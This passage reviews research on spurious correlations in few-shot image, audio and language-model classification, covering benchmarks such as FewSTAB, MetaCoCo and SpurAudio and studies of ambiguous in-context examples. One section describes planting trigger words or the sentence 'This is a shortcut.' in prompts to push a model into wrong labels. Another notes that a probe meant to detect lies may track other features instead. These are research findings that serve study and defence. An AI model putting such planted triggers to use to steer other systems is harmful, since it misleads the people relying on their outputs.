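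## What happens to few-shot accuracy when the background changes

In ordinary few-shot benchmarks, whether a query's background differs from those of the support examples is left to chance. Researchers have built benchmarks that control this difference by selecting pictures with conflicting backgrounds from existing collections, sorting new photographs by their surroundings, or mixing recorded sounds with chosen backgrounds. Unlike the cropping experiments by Luo and colleagues, which removed the background, these benchmarks include backgrounds that can lead a model to choose the wrong class.

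### Selecting pictures that conflict with the support set

*Benchmarking Spurious Bias in Few-Shot Image Classifiers* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2024) introduced FewSTAB, a procedure that builds conflicting tasks from existing image datasets. A captioning model describes each test picture, and software extracts the nouns and adjectives from the description as the picture's attributes. In miniImageNet's test pictures, the procedure found 1,111 different attributes, with about 190 for each class.

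Each task has five random classes, and each class gets one random attribute. Suppose that pigs get "fence" and sheep get "hill". The procedure then chooses the pigs as follows:

1. Every support pig has a fence, and none has a hill or an attribute belonging to the other three classes.
2. Every query pig lacks a fence but has another class's attribute, such as a hill. If too few pictures qualify, pigs that merely lack a fence will do.
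3. Among the candidates for the query set, the procedure takes those with the fewest other common attributes.

The last step is meant to prevent other shortcuts. If most of the pigs stand on grass, a classifier could use the grass instead of the fence. The procedure therefore scores each candidate by adding up how common its other attributes are. If 60% of the candidates show grass and 30% show a man, a pig on grass beside a man scores 0.9, and a pig with neither scores 0. The candidates with the lowest scores go into the query set.

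Zheng and colleagues measured worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on the class that does worst in each task, averaged over tasks. If M_c(t) is the accuracy on class c in task t and there are T tasks, it is

(1/T) Σ min_c M_c(t), summed over t

If a classifier gets 90%, 85%, 80%, 70% and 40% on the five classes of a task, its average accuracy is 73%, but the task is scored at 40%, the accuracy on its worst class. This measure is sensitive to a shortcut that ruins accuracy on one class, but also to chance. With 15 queries per class, random guessing would score about 9% on it, compared with 20% on average accuracy.

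They trained ten few-shot methods, each with a ResNet-12 backbone, and tested them on 3,000 tasks. The table shows the prototypical network's worst-class accuracy on miniImageNet, tieredImageNet (a larger subset of ImageNet), and CUB-200 (images of bird species).

| Pictures | Random tasks, 1 example | Conflicting tasks, 1 example | Random tasks, 5 examples | Conflicting tasks, 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
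| miniImageNet | 21.96% | 14.03% | 51.95% | 32.07% |
| tieredImageNet | 27.13% | 14.50% | 62.53% | 30.95% |
| CUB-200 | 46.61% | 34.62% | 75.68% | 60.06% |

All ten methods did worse on the conflicting tasks, on every dataset and with either number of examples. The drops ranged from 1.9 to 33.2 percentage points. The smallest was for BOIL, which adapts the backbone to each task but leaves the classifier fixed. BOIL scored only 14.1% on the random tasks in that comparison, so its accuracy had little room to fall and the small drop is not evidence of robustness.

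These 2024 results come from small networks given 84-by-84-pixel images. They are more useful for understanding the effect than for estimating its size in a current system.

### Other reasons for the drop

The selected pictures might be harder for any classifier, so a lower score does not prove that the classifiers relied on the fence. Zheng and colleagues provide some evidence on this by adding the selection rules one at a time. On miniImageNet with five examples, using queries that lacked their class's attribute lowered worst-class accuracy by an average of 5.1 points across the ten methods. The drop grew to 13.3 points when the queries also had to contain an attribute from another class, and to 15.1 points after the final selection step.

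Misleading attributes lowered accuracy the most, as expected if the classifiers use shortcuts. But choosing queries that contain these attributes may also select more crowded pictures. If the other class's attribute is "man" or "tractor", the query shows a pig with a man or a tractor, and the pig may be smaller or partly hidden.

Errors and omissions in the captions are another source of doubt. FewSTAB treats an attribute as spurious for a class if some pictures of the class have it and others do not, so a pig's ears would count as spurious if the captions mentioned them only occasionally. Zheng and colleagues argue that the class's own name is excluded because it accompanies every picture, but that requires a captioning model that identifies the pig in every picture. If the model labels some pigs as dogs, "pig" stays on the list of spurious attributes. A task that used it would put easily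 recognised pigs in the support set and harder ones in the query set. Such tasks must be uncommon, since each class has some 190 attributes, but milder versions of the problem may not be.

Captioning models disagree with each other. Zheng and colleagues used each of two models to check the other on the bird pictures, and the measured accuracy was 70% in one direction and 59% in the other. The few-shot methods ranked almost the same whichever model was used, with correlations of 0.98 to 1.00. These correlations support the ranking, but they don't show how much of the drop comes from shortcuts.

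A cleaner test would change only the support pictures. If accuracy recovered when the five support pigs were photographed in different places, the shared fence must have caused the errors.

### Effect on the ranking of methods

Zheng and colleagues' description of FewSTAB as "a new dimension of evaluation" looks rather too strong given their own rank correlations. A rank correlation compares two orderings and equals 1 when they are identical. When methods were ranked by worst-class accuracy, the correlation between random tasks and conflicting tasks was 0.96 to 1.00 with one example. With five examples, it was 0.95 on miniImageNet, 0.90 on tieredImageNet and 0.94 on CUB-200. Someone who chose a method by its results on random tasks would nearly always have chosen the same one using conflicting tasks.

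The correlation was lowest on tieredImageNet, where a method called RENet fell from second place to fifth and another, R2D2, rose from fifth to third. However, the top six methods all scored between 30.0% and 31.2% on the conflicting tasks, with margins of error of 0.7 to 0.8 points. Comparisons between the methods may be more precise than these margins suggest, because all of them were tested on the same tasks, but these small differences are still weak evidence for a new ranking.

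The miniImageNet results are better evidence that the benchmark adds something. With five examples, the prototypical network scored 52.0% on random tasks and R2D2, which fits a small regression to the support set, scored 50.8%. On conflicting tasks the order reversed, with 32.1% for the prototypical network and 35.4% for R2D2. This reversal is well outside the margins of error, and it shows that methods with similar ordinary scores can lose quite different amounts of accuracy on conflicting tasks, even though the overall ranking barely changes.

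### Photographs sorted by context

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *MetaCoCo*, collected new photographs. They searched the web for phrases that combine a class with a context, such as "dog on grass", downloaded about a million pictures and kept those on which two annotators agreed. The benchmark has 175,637 pictures of 100 classes in 155 contexts. The 64 classes with the most pictures are for training, 16 are for validation and 20 for testing. (One of the training classes is "fence", a reminder that the pig's background can be somebody else's object.)

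In the comparison most relevant to backgrounds, Zhang and colleagues tested eight methods on matched tasks, where the support and query pictures share the same contexts, and on shifted tasks, where the contexts differ. They report lower accuracy on the shifted tasks, both with one example and with five.

They place more weight on overall accuracy, which was lower than on earlier benchmarks for every method. The prototypical network with a ResNet-12 backbone averaged 42.7% with one example and 59.5% with five. Across all methods, accuracy ranged from 36.6% to 60.2% with one example and from 50.5% to 72.4% with five.

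Comparing these figures with those from other benchmarks gives little evidence about the effect of context, because the classes differ too. Most of the training classes are animals and vehicles, while the test classes are mainly household objects and clothes. A task may require the model to distinguish a coat from a dress, a sweater and a T-shirt, which would be difficult against any background.

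Many of the contexts aren't backgrounds either. Of the 774 pictures of sinks, 473 belong to the context "white", and others to "round" or "porcelain". A classifier that learns from white sinks and then misses a metal one has generalised badly, but it hasn't mistaken the background for the object. MetaCoCo therefore tests more than whether a classifier can ignore the background.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to measure how much spurious correlation a benchmark contains. They used CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, to compare each picture with its class name. The average similarity was 0.142 for MetaCoCo and between 0.164 and 0.266 for 17 other datasets. On average, MetaCoCo's pictures were slightly more similar to their context names than to their class names. Zhang and colleagues take both results as signs of substantial spurious correlation.

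This does not follow, because the measure is computed on one picture at a time. It would give the same result if every class appeared equally often in every context, with no correlation between them. The training pictures are fairly well spread across contexts. The most common context for dogs is water, which accounts for only 886 of 5,820 pictures.

MetaCoCo is more useful as a new test of remedies. Yue and colleagues had reported that their causal adjustment improved every method they tried. When Zhang and colleagues added it to four methods, with one and five examples, accuracy fell in six of the eight comparisons and rose in two, with changes between −0.7 and +1.0 points. They call this a substantial decrease, but the adjustment made almost no difference. This strengthens the suspicion that its earlier gains came from something other than removing the background's influence.

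Another of their conclusions is doubtful. They argue that self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from pictures without class labels, does not suit this problem. Adding one self-supervised task, predicting how a picture has been rotated, lowered the prototypical network's accuracy from 43.1% to 40.7% with one example. But two self-supervised methods, MoCo and SimCLR, were among the best on the benchmark, with 70.7% and 71.2% with five examples. MoCo and SimCLR also had a larger backbone, so the results do not settle the question.

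### Sounds mixed with unrelated backgrounds

Researchers can control the background more tightly in sound than in photographs, because they can add any background to any recording. *SpurAudio*, the sound benchmark from May 2026, pairs each of its 38 foreground classes with four unrelated backgrounds. It pairs pigs with church bells, an idling engine, rain and a siren.

If x is the foreground recording, b the background, and L_x and L_b their loudness in decibels, the mixture is

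x + α × 10^((L_x − L_b − 8)/20) × b

When α = 1, the background is 8 decibels quieter than the foreground. If both recordings start equally loud, the background keeps about 40% of its amplitude. Annotators then checked the mixtures and discarded those in which the background was inaudible, drowned out the foreground or sounded too much like it. The benchmark includes 16,378 of the 50,116 mixtures.

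In a matched task, the queries use the same backgrounds as the support clips of their class. A shifted task changes the pairings, so a query may have a background that accompanied another class. In a harder version, every background in one class's support set also appears among the queries of all the other classes. The eight test classes then share only five noises (car horn, crying baby, rain, siren and street music), so the rain in a support clip of a pig may also occur in a query of a cough or a ringing phone.

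The table gives the range of results within each family of methods. The gap is matched accuracy minus shifted accuracy in percentage points, on five-way tasks. The small network has four layers.

| Family of methods | Matched accuracy, small network, 5 examples | Gap, small network, 1 example | Gap, small network, 5 examples | Gap, ResNet-12, 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 65.2–75.8% | 2.7 to 6.7 | 6.0 to 12.7 | 5.5 to 11.2 |
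| Meta-learning (training for quick adaptation) | 57.3–72.6% | −1.6 to 4.6 | 4.2 to 5.5 | 3.7 to 13.4 |
| Comparing distances or similarities | 71.9–81.8% | 2.3 to 7.6 | 4.6 to 12.4 | 5.7 to 10.5 |
| Contrastive pre-training | 59.6–76.3% | 1.8 to 3.4 | 5.9 to 8.8 | — |
| Classifying all queries together | 48.4–72.3% | −0.4 to 2.7 | 1.0 to 9.7 | 3.2 to 5.4 |

With five examples, every method lost accuracy on the shifted tasks, and all of them lost more on the harder version. The families overlap so much that a method's family does little to predict its drop in accuracy. The drop also depends on the method's backbone. R2D2 lost 5.5 points with the small network and 13.4 with ResNet-12.

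A method can also have a small gap because its accuracy is low even on matched tasks. Most of the methods that classify all queries together lost little accuracy with the small network, but five of the six were below 59% on matched tasks. DN4 had the highest accuracy on shifted tasks with both backbones, at 72.6% and 78.4% with five examples. It compares many local features instead of one summary of the whole clip. *SpurAudio* suggests that this lets it match the pig's sounds and ignore the parts dominated by the background.

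### Testing the foreground alone and swapping classifiers

SpurAudio also includes a control with the background removed from the queries but not from the support clips. Accuracy on these clean queries was higher than on shifted ones and lower than on matched ones. This suggests that the right background helps the classifier and the wrong one misleads it. However, removing the background also makes the queries sound less like the support clips, and that mismatch alone could explain why accuracy was lower on clean queries than on matched ones.

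Comparing matched and shifted queries avoids this problem because both mix the same foreground classes with background sound at the same relative loudness. Noise can hide part of a pig's grunt in either case, so the drop in accuracy most likely comes from how the sounds are paired.

*SpurAudio* concludes from the results with swapped classifiers that the gap comes mainly from the length of the feature vector. Mixed clips did have shorter vectors than clean ones, averaging 58.7 against 83.3 for the prototypical network. But matched and shifted queries are both mixed clips, so length can explain the gap between them only if some backgrounds shorten the vector more than others.

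The accuracy results only partly support this explanation. Baseline and Baseline++ are similar fine-tuning methods, but Baseline++ compares only the direction of the vectors. With the small network and five examples, the gap was 6.0 points for Baseline++ and 12.7 for Baseline. With ResNet-12, that advantage disappeared, and the gaps were 11.2 and 10.8 points, respectively. *SpurAudio* notes that in deeper networks the background also changes the vector's direction.

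### Why the gap widens with more examples

When the background changes, accuracy in both FewSTAB and SpurAudio usually drops by more points with five examples than with one. Zheng and colleagues explain that a single example is not enough to show a correlation. If the only support image of a pig includes a fence, it also includes a particular pose, light and patch of mud, and the label goes with each of these as much as with the fence. But if five support pigs have only the fence in common, averaging in a prototype classifier shrinks the independent details to about 45% of their usual size (1/√5) and leaves the fence at full strength.

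If 80% of pigs stand behind fences and support pictures are sampled at random, a one-example task is nearly as biased as a task constructed to have a fence in every support picture. With five random examples, all five pigs have fences only about a third of the time. Extra examples therefore reduce the bias in randomly sampled tasks but not in constructed ones.

The gap widens partly because the network has more accuracy to lose with five examples than with one. On miniImageNet, the prototypical network lost 36% of its worst-class accuracy on the conflicting tasks with one example and 38% with five. On tieredImageNet it lost 47% and 51%, and on the birds the loss shrank from 26% to 21%. FewSTAB is therefore weak evidence that the share of accuracy lost grows with more examples.

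SpurAudio gives stronger evidence. With the small network, the prototypical network's accuracy fell from 52.1% to 49.8% with one example and from 71.9% to 61.2% with five, relative losses of 4% and 15%.

The way the tasks are built may explain some of this increase. Each class has four backgrounds. If a matched task picks among them at random, a query shares its background with a single support clip 25% of the time, but with at least one of five support clips 76% of the time. With one example, then, the background seldom helps even in matched tasks, so changing it lowers accuracy only slightly.

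Every method that *SpurAudio* tested on the smaller backbones did better on shifted tasks with five examples than with one, but the extra examples helped less than they did on matched tasks. For the prototypical network, going from one example to five added 20 points on matched tasks and 11 on shifted ones.

Zheng and colleagues also varied the number of examples per task during the earlier training on base classes. Training on five-example tasks instead of one-example tasks did not consistently make methods more robust. For CAN, which compares support and query features directly, it helped most on miniImageNet when the test tasks also had five examples, and less when they had one or ten.

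### Large pre-trained audio models

*SpurAudio* tested whether a larger backbone would remove the problem, using several pre-trained models as frozen backbones. CLAP learned to match sounds with text, AudioMAE learned to fill in missing parts of recordings, AST learned from labelled sounds, and Qwen2-Audio-7B is a language model that accepts audio. The table compares the ordinary prototype classifier with Proto-LP, which classifies all the queries together. All figures are for five examples per class.

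| Frozen model | Prototypes, matched | Prototypes, shifted | Proto-LP, matched | Proto-LP, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP | 95.3% | 87.0% | 97.4% | 95.7% |
| AudioMAE | 93.1% | 80.0% | 97.5% | 95.1% |
| AST | 95.9% | 87.4% | 97.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 94.7% | 85.0% | 98.2% | 96.7% |

With prototypes, the large models were far more accurate than the small network on both kinds of task, but their accuracy still fell by 8 to 13 points when the background changed. CLAP's error rate nearly tripled, from 4.7% to 13.0%, while the small network's rose from 28% to 39%. So a strong backbone greatly reduced errors, but the changed background accounted for most of those that remained on shifted tasks.

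The matched scores may overstate how well the models learn new classes from a few examples. *SpurAudio* notes that the models' pre-training data cover the benchmark's sound classes, so pigs may not be new to them, although a few-shot test is meant to use new classes.

Proto-LP reduced the gap to between 1.5 and 2.6 points. It starts from prototypes, links queries with similar features and passes labels along the links, so the unlabelled queries add variety that the support set lacks. A pig recorded over a siren may be far from the support pigs but close to another query that is easier to recognise, and so receive its label through that query.

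Proto-LP depends on having many queries at once. These tests used ten from each class, but a microphone on a farm wouldn't record the classes in equal numbers, and a system that must label each sound as it arrives can't wait for the others. Proto-LP also needs features that already group the classes well. With the small network, it reached only 56.6% accuracy on matched tasks.

Classifying queries together isn't enough to make the gap small, since BPA also does this and had gaps of 9.5 to 12.3 points. Comparing only the directions of vectors wasn't enough either. Baseline++ does this, and its gaps of 8.7 to 12.2 points were about the same as the prototype classifier's. This is hard to reconcile with *SpurAudio*'s claim that classifiers which ignore vector length reduce the gap by an order of magnitude.

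### Limits of artificial mixing

SpurAudio's clips are artificial mixtures, such as a pig under church bells, and they probably exaggerate the problem in one respect. The annotators discarded clips with inaudible backgrounds, so every remaining clip has a clear background cue, whereas many real recordings have hardly any. The shifted tasks also change the pairings of sounds and backgrounds throughout. If only one recording in ten came from a new setting, CLAP with prototypes would lose about 0.8 points of average accuracy instead of 8.3, although accuracy on the recordings from that setting would drop just as much.

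Other choices make the test milder than it could be. The annotators removed backgrounds that resembled the foreground, and each class has four backgrounds, whereas a real collection of pig sounds might come from one farm. The gap also grew when the researchers raised α to make the background louder. They chose 8 decibels because measurements of noisy daily settings average 7 to 8, with most between 2 and 14. Those measurements come from a study of older adults with hearing loss listening to speech, so they are only a loose guide to animal recordings, but they suggest that backgrounds louder than the test's are common.

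*SpurAudio* defends the realism of its clips by showing that their CLAP features are close to those of real recordings from FSD50K, a large public collection. This similarity supports the claim that the mixtures sound plausible, but it cannot show that pigs and particular backgrounds occur together as consistently in real recordings as they do in the tasks. The mixing is therefore probably a smaller problem than the strength of the correlation, which the researchers set and which varies across real collections.

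### Agreement between the benchmarks and later image tests

Accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks when the query's context no longer matched the support set. This agreement is more convincing because the benchmarks have different weaknesses. FewSTAB may select pictures that are hard for other reasons, but SpurAudio keeps the foreground classes and loudness the same. SpurAudio's clips are artificial, but the other two benchmarks use real photographs. The sizes of the drops can't be compared because FewSTAB reports accuracy on the worst class in each task, while the others report averages.

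The image results are now dated. *Enhancing Environmental Robustness in Few-shot Learning via Conditional Representation Learning* (Guo, Wu et al., 2025) reports that the best methods average about 90% accuracy on miniImageNet with a single example, far above the networks in the 2024 tests. Results from large audio models suggest that stronger image backbones would make fewer mistakes but still lose accuracy when the background changes, though this is an extrapolation from sound to images.

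Guo and colleagues built a benchmark of more than 400,000 images to imitate real conditions. It covers animals, insects, fungi, minerals, plant diseases and ancient Chinese inscriptions, with the inscriptions making up about three quarters of the images. At least three people judged each image. Clear ones became support examples, and an image became a query if it had at least one of these difficulties:

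- The object resembles its background in colour or texture.
- The object fills less than about 1% of the image.
- More than half of the object's important features are missing.
- The image is blurred or noisy, in some cases because the researchers altered it.

Existing methods did much worse on these queries than on easier ones. Guo and colleagues' method, CRLNet, compares the support and query images region by region, uses the result to give more weight to the parts that seem to matter for the class, and then recomputes both images' features. They report improvements of 6.8% to 17.0% over the best earlier methods.

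These results are relevant to recognising a distant pig in poor light, but they don't measure reliance on shortcuts. A classifier that ignored backgrounds would still struggle with a blurred animal or one that fills 1% of the picture. Only the rule about camouflage concerns the background directly, and a camouflaged animal is hard to see wherever the support pictures came from. CRLNet compares support and query images, so it could even favour a fence that appears in both, because the fence would be one of the best-matching regions.

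## Ambiguous examples in prompts to language and vision-language models

The few-shot classifiers described so far receive each class label as a number, but a large language model, or a vision-language model, which takes pictures as well as text, usually receives a word. When a prompt contains five photographs of fenced pigs labelled "pig", the model can draw on the many texts and captions in its training data that use that word, including many about pigs without fences. The word therefore supplies the prior that Xu and Tenenbaum's learners needed, and can indicate that the label refers to the animal even though the photographs are equally consistent with the fence.

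The label "pig" helps a model interpret ambiguous examples only if pre-training tied the word to the animal more than to the farmyard. The label "class A" doesn't provide this help, nor does a label for a new concept, such as a farm's private name for pigs with a certain skin condition. A model can learn to rely on the fence from pre-training or from the examples in the prompt, and testing for one of these sources reveals little about the other.

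### Two features that agree in every example

Suppose a prompt contains the first four texts below with their labels, and the model has to label the last two. The example is modelled on one in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023).

| Text | Label in the prompt | Sentiment rule | Topic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gripping film with a superb cast | 1 | 1 | 1 |
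| I laughed through the whole movie | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The soup was cold and the waiter was rude | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overpriced pasta and a sticky table | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The best dumplings in the city | none | 1 | 0 |
| A dull film with a silly ending | none | 0 | 1 |

If every positive review in a prompt is about a film and every negative review is about a restaurant, the labels could mean "positive" and "negative" or "film" and "restaurant". As with the pig and the fence, more examples of the same kind would not change the odds between the two rules.

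Better labels or conflicting examples would help distinguish a sentiment task from a topic task. If people are 50 times as likely to use the labels "positive" and "negative" for a sentiment task as for a topic task, those labels multiply the odds for sentiment by 50. A conflicting example is one where the two tasks call for different labels, such as the dumpling review with the label 1. If one label in ten is wrong, that review multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and eight such reviews multiply them by about 43 million. Language models respond to both kinds of evidence, but in very different proportions from these.

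### Which feature GPT-3 followed

Si and colleagues ran their tests in January 2023 on two versions of GPT-3 that are now several generations old. Davinci was trained only to predict text, while text-davinci-002 was also trained to follow instructions. Each prompt held 16 examples, eight labeled "0" and eight labeled "1", with two features that always pointed to the same label. The researchers then tested the model on 1,200 texts in which the features disagreed and counted how often its answers followed each feature, where 50% means no preference.

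On reviews, both models generally relied on sentiment rather than topic, length, punctuation or the presence of a word such as "food". On online comments, neither model showed a clear preference between toxicity and features such as the religion or gender mentioned.

The two models behaved differently on pairs of sentences, where the standard task is to judge whether the first implies the second. In one set of prompts, the pairs with one label came from government documents and the pairs with the other came from fiction. Davinci sorted new pairs by source 87.9% of the time, compared with 28.7% for text-davinci-002. The source of a text is similar to the background of a photograph, so Davinci did the equivalent of learning the fence instead of the pig. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction training may have exposed text-davinci-002 to similar tasks. If so, it did better because it recognised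 a familiar task, and users cannot count on the same results with unfamiliar ones.

### Label words, instructions and conflicting examples

The researchers then tried to steer the models towards one feature. In the table, the "standard" feature is the one the dataset was built for, such as toxicity, and the "alternative" is the competing feature, such as length. The figures are the share of answers that followed the intended feature, averaged over datasets. The columns for the standard feature exclude the reviews, where the models already followed sentiment without steering.

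| Change to the prompt | Standard, Davinci | Standard, text-davinci-002 | Alternative, Davinci | Alternative, text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 59.1% | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Meaningful label words | 51.4% | 66.2% | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| Instruction naming the feature | 41.1% | 71.3% | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| Explanation after each example | 53.9% | 66.0% | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Half the examples conflicting | 52.4% | 68.5% | 65.5% | 51.6% |

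Instructions barely helped Davinci but helped text-davinci-002 considerably, as one would expect from their training. The last row is more surprising. Text-davinci-002 followed the alternative feature only 51.6% of the time, even though eight of the 16 examples contradicted the unwanted feature, which should have been enough for an ideal learner to rule it out. Si and colleagues take this as a sign that in-context learning works partly by recognising a known task, and only partly by learning how the inputs relate to the labels.

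Naming the feature worked best when the feature concerned what a text is about. With label words such as "government" and "fiction", text-davinci-002 sorted sentence pairs by source 95.5% of the time, compared with 66.0% when it had eight conflicting examples and no names. For length, meaningful label words lowered the score from 27.3% to 22.8%, and even an explanation after every example raised it only to 53.8%. "Pig" is the kind of name that helps, but naming a class helps much less when the class depends on something harder to put into words.

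### People and models with arbitrary labels

In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) gave the same ambiguous tasks to people and to GPT-3-era models. In their benchmark, AmbiBench, a sentence such as "The duck is in the canyon" contains both an animal and an outdoor place, but its label, X or Y, depends on only one of them. The benchmark has six such features, arranged in three pairs.

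In the first experiment, each prompt had two labelled sentences, one per class, which did not show which feature determined the label. An instruction either named the feature or replaced it with the words "category withheld". When the instruction named the feature, people made no mistakes on five of the six tasks, and the two best models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, came close. Other models did poorly, including the full-sized Davinci without instruction training. When the instruction withheld the feature, people and many of the models scored about 50%, as expected from guessing. The exception was negation ("may not be in the film studio"), which people treated as the relevant feature every time without being told. This inductive bias led to correct answers only because the label did depend on negation.

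The second experiment replaced the instruction with up to twenty labelled examples. The two features varied separately, like the coin-flip features in the counting formula. If they are independent, the wrong feature remains consistent with k examples with probability (1/2)^(k−1), which is 6% after five examples and 0.2% after ten. An ideal learner would soon be nearly perfect. All the models fell well short of that, though text-davinci-002 beat the human participants. Tamkin and colleagues warn against calling this result superhuman, because the participants were online contractors who may have tired over twenty sentences.

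Size alone did not help. The smaller Curie model did better than Davinci, and training on human feedback improved Davinci but made Curie worse.

This is a kinder test than the ten farm photographs, where more pictures from the same farm would never break the tie.

### Shortcuts planted in the prompt

Other researchers have added the spurious feature themselves. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) took a four-example prompt and added a trigger to every example with one label. The trigger was either an ordinary word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." They then added the same trigger to test texts with the other label. A model that classifies texts by their meaning should be unaffected.

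The accuracy of GPT-2 large (2019) on film reviews fell from 63.5% to 22.0% with the trigger word, far below chance. The table averages the drops in accuracy of four OPT models, a family released in 2022, over the study's four datasets.

| Model (billions of weights) | Average loss, trigger word | Average loss, trigger sentence |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 8.8 points | 29.6 points |
| OPT-2.7B | 5.4 points | 30.9 points |
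| OPT-6.7B | 9.4 points | 29.5 points |
| OPT-13B | 18.9 points | 32.9 points |

Two controls support the conclusion that the models used the trigger, and they indicate that the loss of accuracy requires triggers in both the prompt and the test texts. When triggers were only in the prompt, accuracy changed by less than 5 points in all but one case. When they were only in the test texts, it changed by less than 4 points.

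Tang and colleagues also conclude that larger models rely more on shortcuts, but the averages support this only weakly. The largest model stands out when the trigger is a word, but the four models are nearly level when it is a sentence, and on product reviews the largest lost the least. In prompts with eight examples, they also found that a trigger in one example did more harm than a trigger in four. This is hard to explain, because a trigger that appears once is a poorer predictor of the label.

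A planted sentence such as "This is a shortcut." is artificial because nobody would write it by accident. Style is a more realistic shortcut, and imitations of Shakespeare and the Bible also worked as triggers. Length is more realistic still. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, filled prompts with the longest texts of one class and the shortest of the other, usually 16 in all. They tested five models with 2.7 to 8 billion weights, including Llama 3 8B. Accuracy fell on test texts whose length did not match that of the examples in their class. On one dataset, a difference of about three words between the class averages was enough to lower accuracy.

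The bias generally appeared at around eight examples and typically grew stronger up to 32, much as the gap in SpurAudio widened with more examples. Model size had no consistent effect in the OPT family, although Tang and colleagues thought they had found one there.

Examples in a prompt can also counter a bias that a model has already learned. Schoch and Ji fine-tuned models on data with a length bias, then countered it with prompts whose examples had the opposite bias, without changing the weights again.

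### Ambiguous examples in newer models

Ambiguous examples still reduce accuracy in current models. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) tested two Qwen models, with 30 and 235 billion parameters, using two pools of examples. Examples in one pool fitted more than one task, while those in the other identified the intended task. The template, number of examples and test questions were the same for both pools, so only the examples differed, a control that the image benchmarks lack. Accuracy was consistently higher with the identifying examples, and the gap generally widened as the number of examples rose from two to eight.

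However, a few unambiguous examples can be enough for a model to infer the intended task. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) studied Gemma-2 2B, a small open model, with prompts in which seven of the ten examples were also consistent with simply copying the input. The model still gave the intended answer 95% of the time. To find out which examples it relied on, the researchers replaced the internal signals from some of them with signals recorded on other prompts. Replacing the signals from the seven ambiguous examples had little effect, but replacing the signals from the other three with signals from ambiguous prompts reduced accuracy almost to zero. The model therefore relied mainly on the three unambiguous examples, rather than averaging all ten the way a prototype classifier does.

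A model that responds more strongly to examples can do worse when the examples mislead. *When Context Misleads* (2026) tested whether models answer according to reality or according to a false rule in the prompt. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were better at ordinary in-context learning but less resistant to the false rules, and removing the examples restored more correct answers than removing any other part of the prompt. Some of the strongest current models were vulnerable too, and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the realistic answer only 13.56% of the time. This failure differs from learning the fence instead of the pig, because a false rule contradicts what the model has learned and five examples of fenced pigs do not. Still, the results make it less safe to assume that the meaning of "pig" will always outweigh what the examples have in common.

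### Training a model to expect broken correlations

If the preference for one feature comes from earlier training, suitable training should change it. Tamkin and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Davinci on only 272 prompts from four of their tasks. Both features varied in these prompts, so the model had to work out which one mattered. On the two tasks left out of the training, the fine-tuned model matched text-davinci-002 and, over the first eight examples, apparently beat it. Fine-tuning on prompts in which only one feature varied brought no improvement, so the gain came from practice with ambiguous prompts.

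Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment with pictures in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on sequences of labelled Waterbirds pictures followed by a picture to classify. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a theory of the problem because the researchers control all the data the model is trained on, though it is not a mathematical proof.

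Ordinary training failed in two ways. The network ignored the examples and memorised the task in its weights, so 512 examples gave about the same worst-group accuracy as two. It also did better on birds with matching backgrounds. The researchers fixed the first problem by shuffling the order of the feature numbers differently for each sequence, so that the network had to use the examples to learn what each number meant. For the second, they kept the correlation in the examples but sampled the pictures to be classified equally from all four groups, so that a network relying on the background would make frequent mistakes during training.

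With both changes, the network outperformed standard training and a well-known method that minimises the error of the worst group. Its advantage was large only after the researchers strengthened the background signal, because their backbone, DINOv2, represents birds much more clearly than backgrounds. A linear classifier could identify the kind of bird from DINOv2's features about 95% of the time, but the background only about 65% of the time.

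The skill of ignoring spurious features did not carry over to new tasks with different ones. Training on many artificial tasks fixed this when the new tasks were built in a similar way, but worked much less reliably otherwise. Harutyunyan and colleagues also needed to know the background of each training picture. A model can evidently learn to ignore spurious features, but it needs training on many examples of features that turn out not to matter.

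### Ranking features by strength

An informal series of experiments from 2026 suggests that when two features agree in every training example, it is possible to predict which one a model will learn, at least for fine-tuned language models. In the leading example, Qwen3-1.7B learned to tell Spanish code from English prose, with the arbitrary labels X and Y. When it was then given Spanish prose and English code, it sorted them by language.

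The researcher repeated this with 37 features, including language, lying, passages in capital letters, and a planted nonsense word. These give 666 pairs, of which 663 were usable, and each pair can be correlated in two ways, for a total of 1,326 contests. In each contest, the margin is the average log-odds in favour of one feature on the two kinds of conflicting passage. The method then gives every feature a strength s, chosen so that

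margin of A over B ≈ s_A − s_B

It works like chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of a game. With made-up strengths of 9 for language and 4 for code, the expected margin would be 5, or odds of about 150 to 1 for language.

To test the ranking, the researcher left out one pair at a time and predicted its winner from the others. The predictions were right for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with a probe, a linear classifier on the model's frozen internal features. The fine-tuning ranking also agreed well with those from four other models (rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.92). Language and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest features, while lying, flattery and harmful advice were among the weakest. A classifier meant to detect lies could therefore easily detect something else instead.

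The probe result follows from the same arithmetic as the two-number model. Let a be the change in the features when a pig appears and b the change when a fence appears. If the probe points along the difference between the class averages, a + b, a pig without a fence gets the score

(a + b) · (a − b) / 2 = (|a|² − |b|²) / 2

Here a = (2, 0) and b = (0, 6), which gives (4 − 36)/2 = −16, the same as the prototype classifier's score for the forest pig. The feature that changes the numbers more determines the prediction. This explanation works less well for fine-tuning, and some small planted marks had far more influence than their effect on the numbers would suggest.

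Naming the intended feature in the prompt during fine-tuning usually moved the model towards it, but hardly affected the probe. Conflicting examples helped both the model and the probe, and their effect depended on their number rather than their share of the training set. This is in tension with Chew and Wang's worry about dilution. In 69% of pairs, training on one complete type of conflicting passage was enough for the model to handle the other type as well. In the farm example, adding unfenced pigs would often teach the model to handle fenced sheep. This transfer failed when the unwanted feature was much stronger than the intended one.

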